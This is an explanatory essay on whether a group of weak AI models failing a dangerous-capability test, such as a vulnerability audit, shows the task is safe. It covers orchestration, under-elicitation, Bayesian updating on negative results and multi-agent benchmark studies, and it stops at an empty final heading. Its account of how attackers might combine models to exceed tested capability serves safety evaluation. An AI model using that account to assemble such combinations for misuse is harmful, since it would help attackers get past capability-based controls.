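# What it shows when a combination of weak AI models fails a dangerous-capability test

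## What is being tested, and why a failure is reported as reassuring

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can carry out tasks that someone could use to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers run them before releasing a model, and government bodies run their own. These tests usually examine a single model. In a decomposition experiment, researchers split a task into parts, give the parts to several weaker models, and see whether the group can complete the task when no member can do so alone. When the group fails, some readers are reassured because they conclude that the task requires one highly capable model, and that the danger can therefore be controlled by restricting access to such models.

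Researchers test groups of models because testing each model separately can miss what they do together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that pairs of models completed tasks that neither model completed alone, and they called their results only a lower bound on what such pairs can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns more generally that tests of individual models may understate the risk once models interact. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AI as versatile as a human may first appear as a network of weaker systems with complementary skills. They observe that most safety methods assume a single powerful system.

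### A code audit as an example

Auditing a large codebase for defects is a harmless task that shows how such a group works. A program may have several thousand functions, too many for one model to read carefully in a single pass. A person or a model has to plan which functions to read first and which to group together. Other models read the functions and report suspected defects. Another set of models checks the reports, for instance by running a test that fails if the defect is real. The last step is joining, which means merging the surviving reports into one list, removing duplicates, and noticing where two oddities that look harmless combine into a serious fault.

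The models that work together on the audit form a composite, and each of them is a component model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI system" for a setup that combines one or more models with other components, so a composite is one kind of AI system. The orchestration is the plan by which the composite divides the task, assigns the parts, checks the results and combines them. An instruction such as "Read the files that handle user input first, with two readers per file" is part of this plan. The scaffold is the software around a model: its prompts, tools and memory, and the loop that feeds each result back in. It includes the program that opens each file, gives it to the model and stores the answer. Some papers call the scaffold a harness, including *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), which stresses that the harness is part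 of what an evaluation tests and that a restrictive one can lower the score.

Ordinary software in the scaffold can handle much of the task. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit built around a small open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. On its own, the model scored 0.56 at telling a vulnerable function from its repaired version, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. It was more useful for deciding what to examine first. Its ordering put 7.5 times as many confirmed findings in the top ten as a random ordering did, though De Wachter and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound because they chose queues they knew contained a finding. Conventional program analysis and verification handled the rest of the audit.

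Elicitation means getting a system to perform a task as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to a command line, and setups in which several instances of one model criticise each other's answers. Designing an orchestration is therefore also elicitation, applied to a group of models. Testing with too little elicitation, or the wrong kind, is called under-elicitation, and it produces a score below what the system can do. The size of the gap depends partly on the elicitation budget, which is the effort and money the testers spend.

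### Four kinds of composite

The simplest composite is a set of copies of one weak model. Forty copies can read forty files at once, or each read the same file and compare results. The group can therefore cover more material or check it more often, but it has no more knowledge than a single copy, and the copies probably share the same blind spots.

A composite of different weak models adds variety. *HoF-Bench* (2026) describes a code audit with ten inexpensive models, five of them open-weight and five the small versions that companies sell alongside their flagships. The idea came from an earlier probe in which the models' ranking changed from task to task, and no single model was best at all of them. Choosing the models for such a group is hard. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a group's score dropped when one model was removed, and compared the drop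 with that model's score when working alone, across five pools of models and three families of methods for combining them. The two had no statistically significant relationship in 12 of the 15 settings and a weak one in the other three. The method used to combine the models was a much better predictor of the result. Experimenters who fill a composite from the top of a leaderboard may be leaving out the models that would have helped most.

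In the third kind, weak models have access to a strong one. The weak models might read the whole codebase and pass a handful of hard questions to the strong one. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such access can change the result. In its experiment, two models each received half of a puzzle and could exchange messages to solve it. Two copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, averaged 0.35 out of a possible 1. GPT-4.1 nano paired with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.73, and two copies of Sonnet averaged 0.87. Sun and colleagues tested only three such mixed pairings and offer them as proof that the pattern exists, not as a measure of its general size.

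Any of these groups can also have a human organiser. In the audit, this would be an engineer who knows which functions to read side by side and throws out the silly reports. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to supply missing abilities to networks of AI agents, and they concede that including a human arguably makes the idea of a capable network trivial. A human organiser is the natural case for misuse, since attackers are people. An experiment in which software does all the organising does not measure what the attacker's own skill would add.

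If one kind of combination succeeds, a kind that adds further models or help can too, but the failure of the first doesn't show that the second would fail. For example, if copies of one weak model can finish the audit, so can a mixed pool that includes that model, because the organiser can leave the other members idle. But if forty copies all miss a certain type of defect, that is no evidence about a pool in which one model recognises it, or about the same forty copies directed by an engineer who knows where to look. A report that "combinations of weak models" failed is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of combination.

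### What people infer from a negative result

A negative result is a decomposition experiment in which the composite fails. Treating that failure as reassuring resembles a formal argument in safety engineering. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could use evidence that a system lacks the ability to do harm, for example through cyberattacks, to argue that its risk is acceptable. The paper calls this an inability argument. It relies on the premise that a model which shows no dangerous capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with that capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states this premise and disputes it, arguing that passing a test establishes that a capability is present, but failing one is not strong evidence that it is absent. To cover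 composites, the premise must also say that if the experimenters' group failed, every group an attacker could build from similar models would fail as well.

One policy that follows is to restrict the most capable models and worry less about the rest. Anthropic, for example, limited access to its Mythos Preview model to vetted partners. Even if a dangerous task does need a highly capable model, this policy gives only brief protection, because open-weight models soon catch up. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software vulnerability research, could not distinguish one open-weight model from a restricted model that had appeared four months earlier, and it puts the usual lag of open-weight models on security benchmarks at about eight months.

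The other policy is to publish the parameters of weaker models because they are considered harmless even in combination. A mistake here is more serious because a developer can tighten access to a hosted model but cannot recall one that people have downloaded, a point central to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The same paper notes that a weaker model may be only slightly weaker. When OpenAI prepared to publish gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found the model only 1.2 percentage points behind its leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk.

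Some evidence supports the reassuring reading. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) compared seven models on twelve targets. The best found 116 distinct bugs, and the three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. Pooling those three models' lists would give at most 57 bugs, even if none overlapped. According to its logs, each model had inspected between 40 and 71 per cent of the functions at the root of the bugs it never reported, so a failure to look does not explain all the misses. We would expect such a gap if some part of the work really is beyond the weaker models. But the study ran each model separately, and pooling finished lists is one of the crudest ways to combine models, so we don't know what the three would find if one of them planned the search and another checked the results.

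### Two reasons a composite can fail

Suppose the code audit misses a serious defect: one function relies on its caller, in a different file, to check the length of some data, and the caller never does. If the orchestration gives each reader one function at a time, no reader sees the whole problem, so none reports it. If a reader given both functions would spot the fault, the components had the ability and the orchestration failed to use it. But if the readers still cannot follow the reasoning when given both functions, a hint, and as many attempts as they need, then a necessary part of the task is beyond every component. In both cases, the experimenters see a final list without the defect.

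A failure is reassuring only if it occurs because the models lack an ability that the task requires. If they failed because the experimenters organised the work badly, an attacker might organise it differently. Even if the models cannot do one of the steps, a different division of the work may avoid that step.

To isolate the effect of organisation, Sun and colleagues designed puzzles that one copy of a model could usually solve when given all the information. They then gave two copies of the same model half the information each. Across 32 tasks and 11 models, the pairs generally did worse than the single copy, and the weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success. Models repeatedly asserted facts that appeared in neither half, did not request the facts they lacked, settled on an answer before combining the two halves, or accepted their partner's answer without reworking it. Adding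 four instructions to the prompt, one against each of these errors, recovered about 38 per cent of the loss (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 52).

These puzzles do not need cooperation, so an organiser can remove the loss entirely by giving the whole puzzle to one copy. The unrecovered part of the loss therefore need not be a real limit, although the loss falls as models get more capable, and weak models perhaps lack skill at cooperating as they lack other skills. The tasks are synthetic and the groups had two members, so the percentages should not be applied to a hazardous task. The results do show that a combination of models can fail at something its components can do.

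Larger groups have similar problems. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 modes under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. They think better design could improve these systems, but say the failures call for more sophisticated solutions than the existing ones.

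On realistic tasks the two reasons are hard to tell apart. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) ran twelve configurations of open-weight models on ten tasks in which the model had to reproduce a known bug. Almost every run named the faulty function and the missing check. The runs that failed did so at a later step, turning that analysis into a file exact enough to trigger the bug. Models with fewer than 27 billion parameters solved none of the tasks on which the configurations' results differed, which looks very much like a missing ability. Yet the paper concludes that the next improvement is as likely to come from better feedback to the agent as from a larger model.

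One way to find out whether the models or their coordination caused a failure is to change one and hold the other fixed. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) proposes this for failures in causal reasoning. If better models close the gap without any new coordination, the models were deficient, and if better coordination closes it with the same models, the coordination was. For composites, if the same weak models succeed under a new orchestration, the old orchestration was at fault. But a stronger model succeeding under the old orchestration doesn't settle the question, because poor orchestration affects strong models less. In code audits, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) found that a better harness sharply raised the yield of the weaker models but barely changed that of the frontier models. So when a single strong model passes a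 test that the composite failed, either the task needs a strong model or the composite was badly orchestrated.

If neither change has been tried, the verdict depends on how likely the experimenters were to find a working orchestration, and it can go out of date. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a population of agents shifts into coordinated behaviour through better routing and communication alone. Tests of the individual agents would not detect this shift. Tomašev and colleagues also think a smarter orchestration framework could suddenly increase what a network of existing agents can do. Anyone who had already downloaded the weak models could run them under such a framework as soon as it appeared.

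## How much a failed test should change one's mind

If a group of weak models completes a task under one plan, a working orchestration exists, even if a hundred earlier attempts failed. The success has to be genuine, meaning that nobody leaked the answer and the group can do it again. The conclusion that no orchestration works, by contrast, is a claim about every possible plan. An organiser who faces only twenty yes-or-no decisions already has more than a million plans to choose from, and experimenters try only a handful.

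Barnett and Thiergart see this asymmetry as a general limit on testing. They argue that no test can set an upper bound on what a system can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out its full ability. A model that fails may succeed with more training, a different scaffold or a new way of interacting with it. They also argue that failing each part of a task doesn't show that a model can't do the task, since a model that narrowly fails every part might still pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt.

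Barnett and Thiergart concede that if evaluators searched better than attackers do and still found no dangerous ability, that would be evidence about the risk of misuse. Attackers benefit only from abilities that people can bring out, so evaluators need to find only what attackers could find, rather than everything a system could ever do. But they think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of this standard, and they note that publishing a model's weights puts attackers on nearly the same footing as the evaluators.

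The concession matters because nobody can answer whether any plan at all would work. It changes the question to how likely the experimenters would have been to find a working plan if attackers could find one, and that probability can be roughly estimated.

### Updating on a failure

The calculation uses two numbers. The first, p, is the probability, before the experiment, that a working orchestration is within the attacker's reach. "Working" and "within reach" both need to be defined in advance. "Working" might mean finishing the task at least once in fifty attempts, and "within reach" might mean that three engineers with open-weight models could come up with the orchestration in a month. The second number, d, is the detection rate, which is the probability that the experimenters would have found a working orchestration if one were within reach.

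Suppose researchers run experiments on a thousand tasks, and a working orchestration exists for half of them, so that p is 0.5. If d is 0.2, the experimenters find 100 of the 500 and miss 400. The other 500 experiments also fail, because there was nothing to find. Of the 900 failures, 400 conceal a working orchestration, so the probability after a failure is 0.44. If d is 0.9, the experimenters miss only 50, and 50 out of 550 failures is 0.09. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result:

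probability after a failure = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The denominator includes all of 1 − p because the formula assumes that an experiment always fails when no working orchestration exists. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds that a working orchestration exists by 1 − d after a failure. The table gives the probability that one exists after a failure, for three starting probabilities and four detection rates.

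| Probability before (p) | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

A reader who thought a working orchestration very likely to exist, and who trusts the experimenters to find one nine times out of ten if it does, should still put the chance that one exists close to even after they fail. For a failed test to lower an even chance to one in a hundred, the experimenters need a detection rate of about 0.99.

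Medicine has long had experiments that belong at the left of this table. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5 per cent chance of detecting the difference they cared about if it was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. With d at 0.05, a failure lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.49.

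Altman and Bland's title is too strong if taken literally, because a failure lowers the probability at least a little whenever d is above zero. According to the philosopher Elliott Sober, the slogan is appealing because, when a search was unlikely to find anything, the change is so small that ignoring it seems harmless. Dugald Bell, the nineteenth-century geologist whom others credit with the phrase, himself argued from absence when he thought evidence would have been easy to find. He objected to colleagues who believed the sea had once covered the land that it would have left traces in innumerable places, and that geologists had found hardly any.

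Barnett and Thiergart's claim should be read the same way. No failure proves an upper bound, because d never quite reaches 1, but a failure is stronger evidence the closer d is to 1.

### Too few attempts, or the wrong plan

Experimenters can miss a working orchestration through sampling error, where they try it too few times and it fails each time by bad luck, or through search error, where they never try it at all. Statistical methods deal well with sampling error but do very little about search error.

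Consider an orchestration that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts. The probability that 30 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^30, or about 0.55, so experimenters who stop at 30 will more often than not report that the orchestration doesn't work. An attacker who makes 200 attempts with the same orchestration has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs to recognise the success, and the failed attempts mustn't cost too much or raise an alarm. Neither is a difficulty in the code audit, because an automatic test can pick out the one report in fifty that is real.

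A quick rule gives a sense of how much a run of failures rules out. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report that none of their patients has suffered a given complication. The 3 comes from finding the success rate r at which n failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − r) to the power n, which is close to e to the power −rn, and this equals 0.05 when rn is almost exactly 3.

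By this rule of three, 30 failures are consistent with a success rate as high as about 10 per cent, so they don't come close to excluding a rate of 2 per cent. Excluding that rate takes about 150 failures, and excluding a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The number of failures needed depends on how many attempts an attacker would make. If the true rate equals the limit of 3/n, someone who makes as many attempts as the experimenters did will succeed at least once with probability 0.95.

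All of this applies only to the orchestration the experimenters ran. Suppose they run the code audit 300 times, always giving each reader one function at a time, and never find the serious defect. The rule of three then puts the success rate of that plan below about 1 per cent. A plan that gives each reader a function together with its caller might still succeed half the time, because the rule sets no limit for a plan that was not tested. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that a model that correctly answers 60 per cent of a set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but that the same can't be assumed for real tasks, which are not drawn from it.

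People who plan searches at sea have to distinguish the same two errors, and their terms apply here too. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) separates the chance that the missing object is in the area searched ("containment") from the chance that searchers notice it if it is there. For a composite, let c be the probability that the plans tested include a working one, given that one is within reach, and let s be the probability that at least one attempt with that plan succeeds. The detection rate, d, is then roughly c times s. If c is 0.3 and each attempt with the working plan has a 2 per cent chance of success, d is 0.14 with 30 attempts per plan and 0.29 with 200. More attempts reduce sampling error towards zero, but d can never exceed c, and only trying different plans can raise c.

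A paper that reports thousands of runs can look far more thorough than it is. Its thoroughness depends first on how many different plans the runs covered, and then on how different those plans were.

### Ten failures with one cause

Suppose each of ten designs has a 0.2 chance of finding a working orchestration if one exists. If the designs succeed or fail independently, all ten miss it with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, or 0.11. The chance that at least one finds it, d, is then 0.89, and ten failures lower the probability that a working orchestration exists from 0.5 to 0.10. Now suppose all ten designs give each reader a single function, and the defect is invisible to anyone who sees only one. The designs then all fail for the same reason, so the failures after the first add no evidence. d is still 0.2, and the probability after ten failures is 0.44.

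Real sets of designs fall somewhere in between. One team usually writes all the designs, using the same component models, the same scaffold and the same idea of how to divide the task. If a shared assumption is wrong, every design fails.

The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, involved this kind of dependence. Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders carried a beacon designed to give off an acoustic signal in water, but two ships listened for 31 days without picking up either. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later calculated the chance that the ships would have detected at least one beacon if they had passed within range. They estimated that the ships' sensors had at least a 0.9 chance of picking up a working beacon within 1,730 metres, but used 0.9 as the maximum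 because estimates from manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic in past searches. Records of earlier crashes gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the impact. If the beacons survived or broke independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or broke together, it was 0.72. Stone and colleagues gave the second case three times the weight of the first and arrived at 0.77.

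They then multiplied the probability of every location the ships had covered by 0.23, the chance of missing the beacons there, and rescaled all the probabilities to sum to one. This is the formula for a failed decomposition experiment, applied to 75,000 possible crash sites. Leaving the covered area on the map was crucial. When searchers went out again in 2011, they found the wreck within a week, in water that the ships had already covered. Both beacons had apparently failed. The one that investigators recovered gave no signal even on a fully charged battery. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a published comment, points out that nobody would have found the aircraft there if the analysts had treated the area as cleared.

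Applying the same weights to the ten audit designs, a quarter for full independence and three quarters for full dependence, gives a detection rate of 0.37, about the same as two independent designs would give. The weights are a judgement, as they were for the beacons, but some such judgement is unavoidable. Treating ten designs as ten independent tests is also a judgement, and usually a bad one. The experimenters can make the designs more independent by bringing in a second team that hasn't seen the first team's plans, changing the component models, or dividing the work differently, for instance by following a piece of data through the program instead of reading file by file.

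Stone and colleagues also allowed for unknown faults in the search. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any, which seemed improbable if the search had gone as described. The analysts therefore assumed a 0.7 probability that it had been ineffective. This limited the detection rate to at most 0.3, even for a flawless search pattern.

Allowing for a hidden fault can greatly change how much a failed decomposition experiment should lower the probability that a working orchestration exists. Suppose experimenters start with an even chance that one exists, and believe they would find it 95 times in 100 if it did. A failure lowers the probability that it exists to 0.05. But suppose there was also a 30 per cent chance that something had silently ruined the experiment, such as a scaffold that cut off the end of every long file. The detection rate is then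 0.7 times 0.95, or about 0.67, and the probability after a failure is 0.25, five times as high. The failure should also raise the probability that something ruined the experiment from 0.30 to 0.45. Stone and colleagues later wrote that it would have been better to handle the beacons in this way, with a single calculation covering both the state of the beacons and the position of the wreck. They had instead drawn one map that allowed for some chance of beacon failure and another that assumed it.

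### Whether any failure could count

A critic may reply that this reasoning makes every negative result worthless. However many plans the experimenters try, someone can imagine a cleverer one, so the claim that weak models can be dangerous in combination becomes impossible to refute, and there is no reason to run the experiments. The same reasoning also seems to rule out calling any tool safe, since one could always say that nobody has yet found the harmful way to use it.

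The complaint is fair against anyone who sets d at zero. For that person, a failure leaves the probability unchanged whatever the experimenters did, so the experiment could only have confirmed the fear. But the formula does not justify setting d at zero. If d is 0.9, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of ten.

The probability that an experiment succeeds is p times d, so someone who holds that p is 0.5 and d is 0.2 should expect a success one time in ten, and should be ready to say so beforehand. Someone who confidently predicted that the composite would succeed, and who blames a feeble search after it fails, has lowered d to suit the result. A developer who wants the failure to look conclusive could likewise raise d. Both would find this harder if the experimenters had to publish an estimate of d, with reasons, before they ran anything. Clinical researchers face a similar demand when they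 calculate how many patients a trial needs, and Altman and Bland give an example in which researchers made the calculation and then ignored it. They also cite a set of 71 trials without a significant result, of which only 30 per cent were large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting even a 50 per cent difference between treatments.

Experimenters can also raise d, and search theory gives a first idea of how much effort that takes. The field grew out of antisubmarine research by Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy during the Second World War (Richardson 1986, *Search Theory*). *The Theory of Search* (Koopman 1957) uses a detection probability of 1 − e^(−Kz), where z is the effort spent on a place and K measures the searcher's efficiency. Under this formula, each additional unit of effort reduces the chance of a miss by the same fraction. If one month of designing and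 testing orchestrations gives a d of 0.5, two months give 0.75, three give 0.88, and 0.99 takes between six and seven. Nobody has established that searches for orchestrations follow this curve, and effort spent on variations of one bad idea won't follow it at all. Still, diminishing returns of some kind are likely, so the first serious increase in effort should raise d the most.

More effort is one way to raise d. Another, which Barnett and Thiergart suggest, is to give evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of a model without safety training, or permission to train it specifically for the dangerous task. If the evaluators have tried everything an attacker could do, and with better tools, d is almost guaranteed to be high. This argument fails once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, because attackers then have the same tools.

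Any estimate of d needs evidence. Koopman's later paper *An Operational Critique of Detection Laws* argues that, throughout search theory, even a subjective probability about the outside world has to rest on something objective. In the Air France search, the sonar crews had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the ocean floor, which was good reason to believe they would have noticed a field of wreckage. The equivalent for AI is to hide a known ability in a model and count how often testers find it.

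Evidence can also inform the other number, p. It should be high for a task that splits into many small pieces, each of which a program can check, because almost any sensible plan will then work. It should be lower when success depends on one long step that no component model comes near to completing, and tests of single subtasks can sometimes put a limit on p. Setting p at 0.5 for lack of an opinion is not a neutral choice. The same difficulty arises in statistics whenever an event has never yet occurred, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for putting everything one knows into the starting probability. Different "uninformative" starting points can lead to conflicting advice. The paper also warns against using the upper 95 per cent limit as a safe figure in further calculations, where the caution may backfire. After 30 failures the rule of three gives a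 limit of 10 per cent, but this is not the most likely success rate, and a risk estimate that treats it as such will mislead.

So a negative result can be strong evidence, but only about attackers with the capabilities the experimenters had in mind. Once a model's weights are public, what attackers can do with it grows over time. Experimenters who had a 0.9 chance of finding anything that three engineers could devise in a month may have had a much smaller chance of finding what a larger group will devise over five years. The value of p is also higher for the larger group.

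## Controlled comparisons in which combining models did not help

A composite can fail even when its organiser makes no obvious mistake, because the component models have to write and read messages, and one model may build on another's error. Several research teams have measured these drawbacks by giving a composite and a single model the same task and roughly the same amount of computation. Their results are the best evidence that some decomposition experiments fail because of a real obstacle and not just a poor plan.

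### Six benchmarks and four kinds of group

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each model worked as a single agent, meaning a model that acts step by step with tools, and in four kinds of group:

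- Independent: the members work in isolation, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised: an organising model hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- Decentralised: the members discuss their answers with each other in rounds.
- Hybrid: an organising model directs the work, and the members can also talk to each other.

Anthropic withdrew one model before the team could run it on two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The team kept prompts, tools and computation the same throughout, so that differences in score would come from how the agents were organised. The table orders the benchmarks by the single agents' average score and gives the highest and lowest changes from that score that Kim and colleagues report for a group.

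| Benchmark | Single agent | Highest change | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |
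| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |

The average change over all benchmarks and designs was −0.3 per cent, but the result depended heavily on the task. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, without waiting for each other. A single agent working through the same sources in order did not cover them broadly enough.

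In PlanCraft, the task is to make an object from raw materials. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A centralised group assigned the recipe lookup, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Each crafting action also changes the materials left for later ones, as the technology news site The Decoder notes in its account of the study, so the agents could not usefully work in parallel.

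Coordination also used up the budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every design (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the centralised group. The number of turns grew roughly in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.7, where n is the number of agents. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too few tokens left to reason well. This limit applies to a fixed budget, so someone who buys more tokens can use more agents before reaching it.

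Errors spread further when nobody checks them. In the independent design, a wrong figure from one member goes straight into the final answer. Kim and colleagues estimate that this design amplifies errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and that central checking limits the amplification to 4.4 times. These estimates come from an analysis of the tokens in the execution records, and they measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often the groups fail. Failure rates differed much less. Independent groups failed 63 per cent of tasks and single agents 53 per cent, a factor of only 1.2, while centralised groups failed about as often as single agents.

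### The 45 per cent rule and how well it predicts

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. A strong agent leaves few failures for a group to correct, while the overhead of coordination remains. The figure comes from a regression equation fitted to all 260 scores. In it, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236x, where x is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at x = 0.17, or a score of about 45 per cent.

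The crossing point is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the other coefficient held fixed, the crossing could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The rule still correctly predicted, for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, whether the best group would beat the single agent. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

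The whole equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373. The team fitted the equation to four fifths of the configurations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every configuration had been left out once. An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean predictions no better than always guessing the average score. At 0.373, the squared errors are 37 per cent smaller than with that guess, and the typical error is only about 21 per cent smaller. A four-parameter version that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools in the task and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little.

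The equation is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores, and it picked the best of the five designs for 87 per cent of the configurations left out. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted its scores poorly. A hazardous task would also be a new benchmark, so the equation can't predict how well a composite would do on it.

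### What gets lost between models

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason why splitting should hurt. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model has read and worked out, and M the message that one member of a group writes from C and passes on. A model that holds C could write M itself and then do whatever the recipient would do with it. The best possible use of C therefore gives at least as few errors as the best possible use of M. The formal version is the data processing inequality:

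I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. In the code audit, a reader who has seen a whole file can do anything that a colleague who has seen only a summary of it could do.

The proof compares ideal readers with unlimited reasoning ability. Source code contains all the information about its own defects, but a weak model can read every line and still miss them. Tran and Kiela also say that the guarantee no longer holds when a model makes poor use of what it has read, as happens with long or noisy material. A weak model facing several thousand functions is in that position, so the inequality no longer shows that a single model is better than a group, and a well-organised group may do better.

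Tran and Kiela's experiment used questions that require linking several facts. They compared single models with five group designs, which divided the same budget of thinking tokens among their members. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model was the best system or statistically tied with it. At 500 tokens, for example, the single model averaged 0.390 across models and question sets, while the best group design, in which two members debated, averaged 0.380. At 100 tokens the debating group averaged 0.370 and the single model 0.290, though they say that neither approach produces useful reasoning with so few tokens. They also found that Google's Gemini models didn't keep consistently to the requested budget. Groups made several calls and produced more visible reasoning than a single model with the same nominal budget, which can make groups look better than they are.

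*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tests handovers between agents without running the agents that would do the work. A model is given a fixed network of subtasks, assigns them to agents and decides how much of each result to pass on. A simulator then calculates the outcome. An omitted handover halves the quality of the information that the next subtask needs, and losses multiply along a chain. If ten handovers in a row each preserve 90 per cent of the quality, about 35 per cent is left at the end. Ren and colleagues found that preserving essential information mattered more than adding agents, and that working in parallel had diminishing returns as coordination failures built up.

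The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.816 with the quality of real runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That figure is based on six planning models, and dropping one changes it to between 0.42 and 0.95, depending on which is dropped. More usefully here, the real runs improved when the team restored handovers that the simulation had shown to be missing. An attacker could also find and repair the faults behind losses of this kind.

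### A test in which the group should have won

Under the 45 per cent rule, groups should help when their members are weak, a prediction that matters for decomposition experiments. Yang and Shi (2026) tested it in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, using customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another model playing the customer. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and published a log of every later change. Their composite used three copies of one model. The organiser talked to the customer, the second copy operated the database, and the third advised on company policy.

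A token ceiling limited each of the composite's conversations to four times what the single model needed for a fairly long one. Thirteen combinations of model and company passed the basic technical checks. The composite did worse than the single model in 12 of them and tied in the other. The single model scored clearly below 45 per cent, where the rule predicts a gain from combining models, in only two of the 13. In those two, the composite scored 12.0 per cent against the single model's 34.0, and 19.3 against 32.7.

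Conversations that hit the ceiling accounted for 74 per cent of the average loss over the 13 combinations. Yang and Shi therefore removed the ceiling in the two low-scoring cases. One combination then matched the single model, at 5.5 times its median token use, while the other still scored 10 points lower.

The composite had a serious defect, however. The organiser never saw the list of tools that the database agent could use. Of its orders to change the database, 13 per cent named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only a quarter exactly as written, although the registered plan required 90 per cent. Showing the organiser the list raised the share to 72 per cent in a small trial of 18 orders. The plan called for a full re-run after such a repair, but Yang and Shi acknowledge that they didn't carry one out.

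In a control run, one copy of the model did all the planning and reviewing under the same ceiling. It scored 36.0 and 27.3 per cent in the two low-scoring cases, well above the composite and statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary single model. This copy could also see the tool list, so the composite's loss came from dividing the work or from hiding the list, but the experiment cannot show which.

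### An engineer's question and an attacker's

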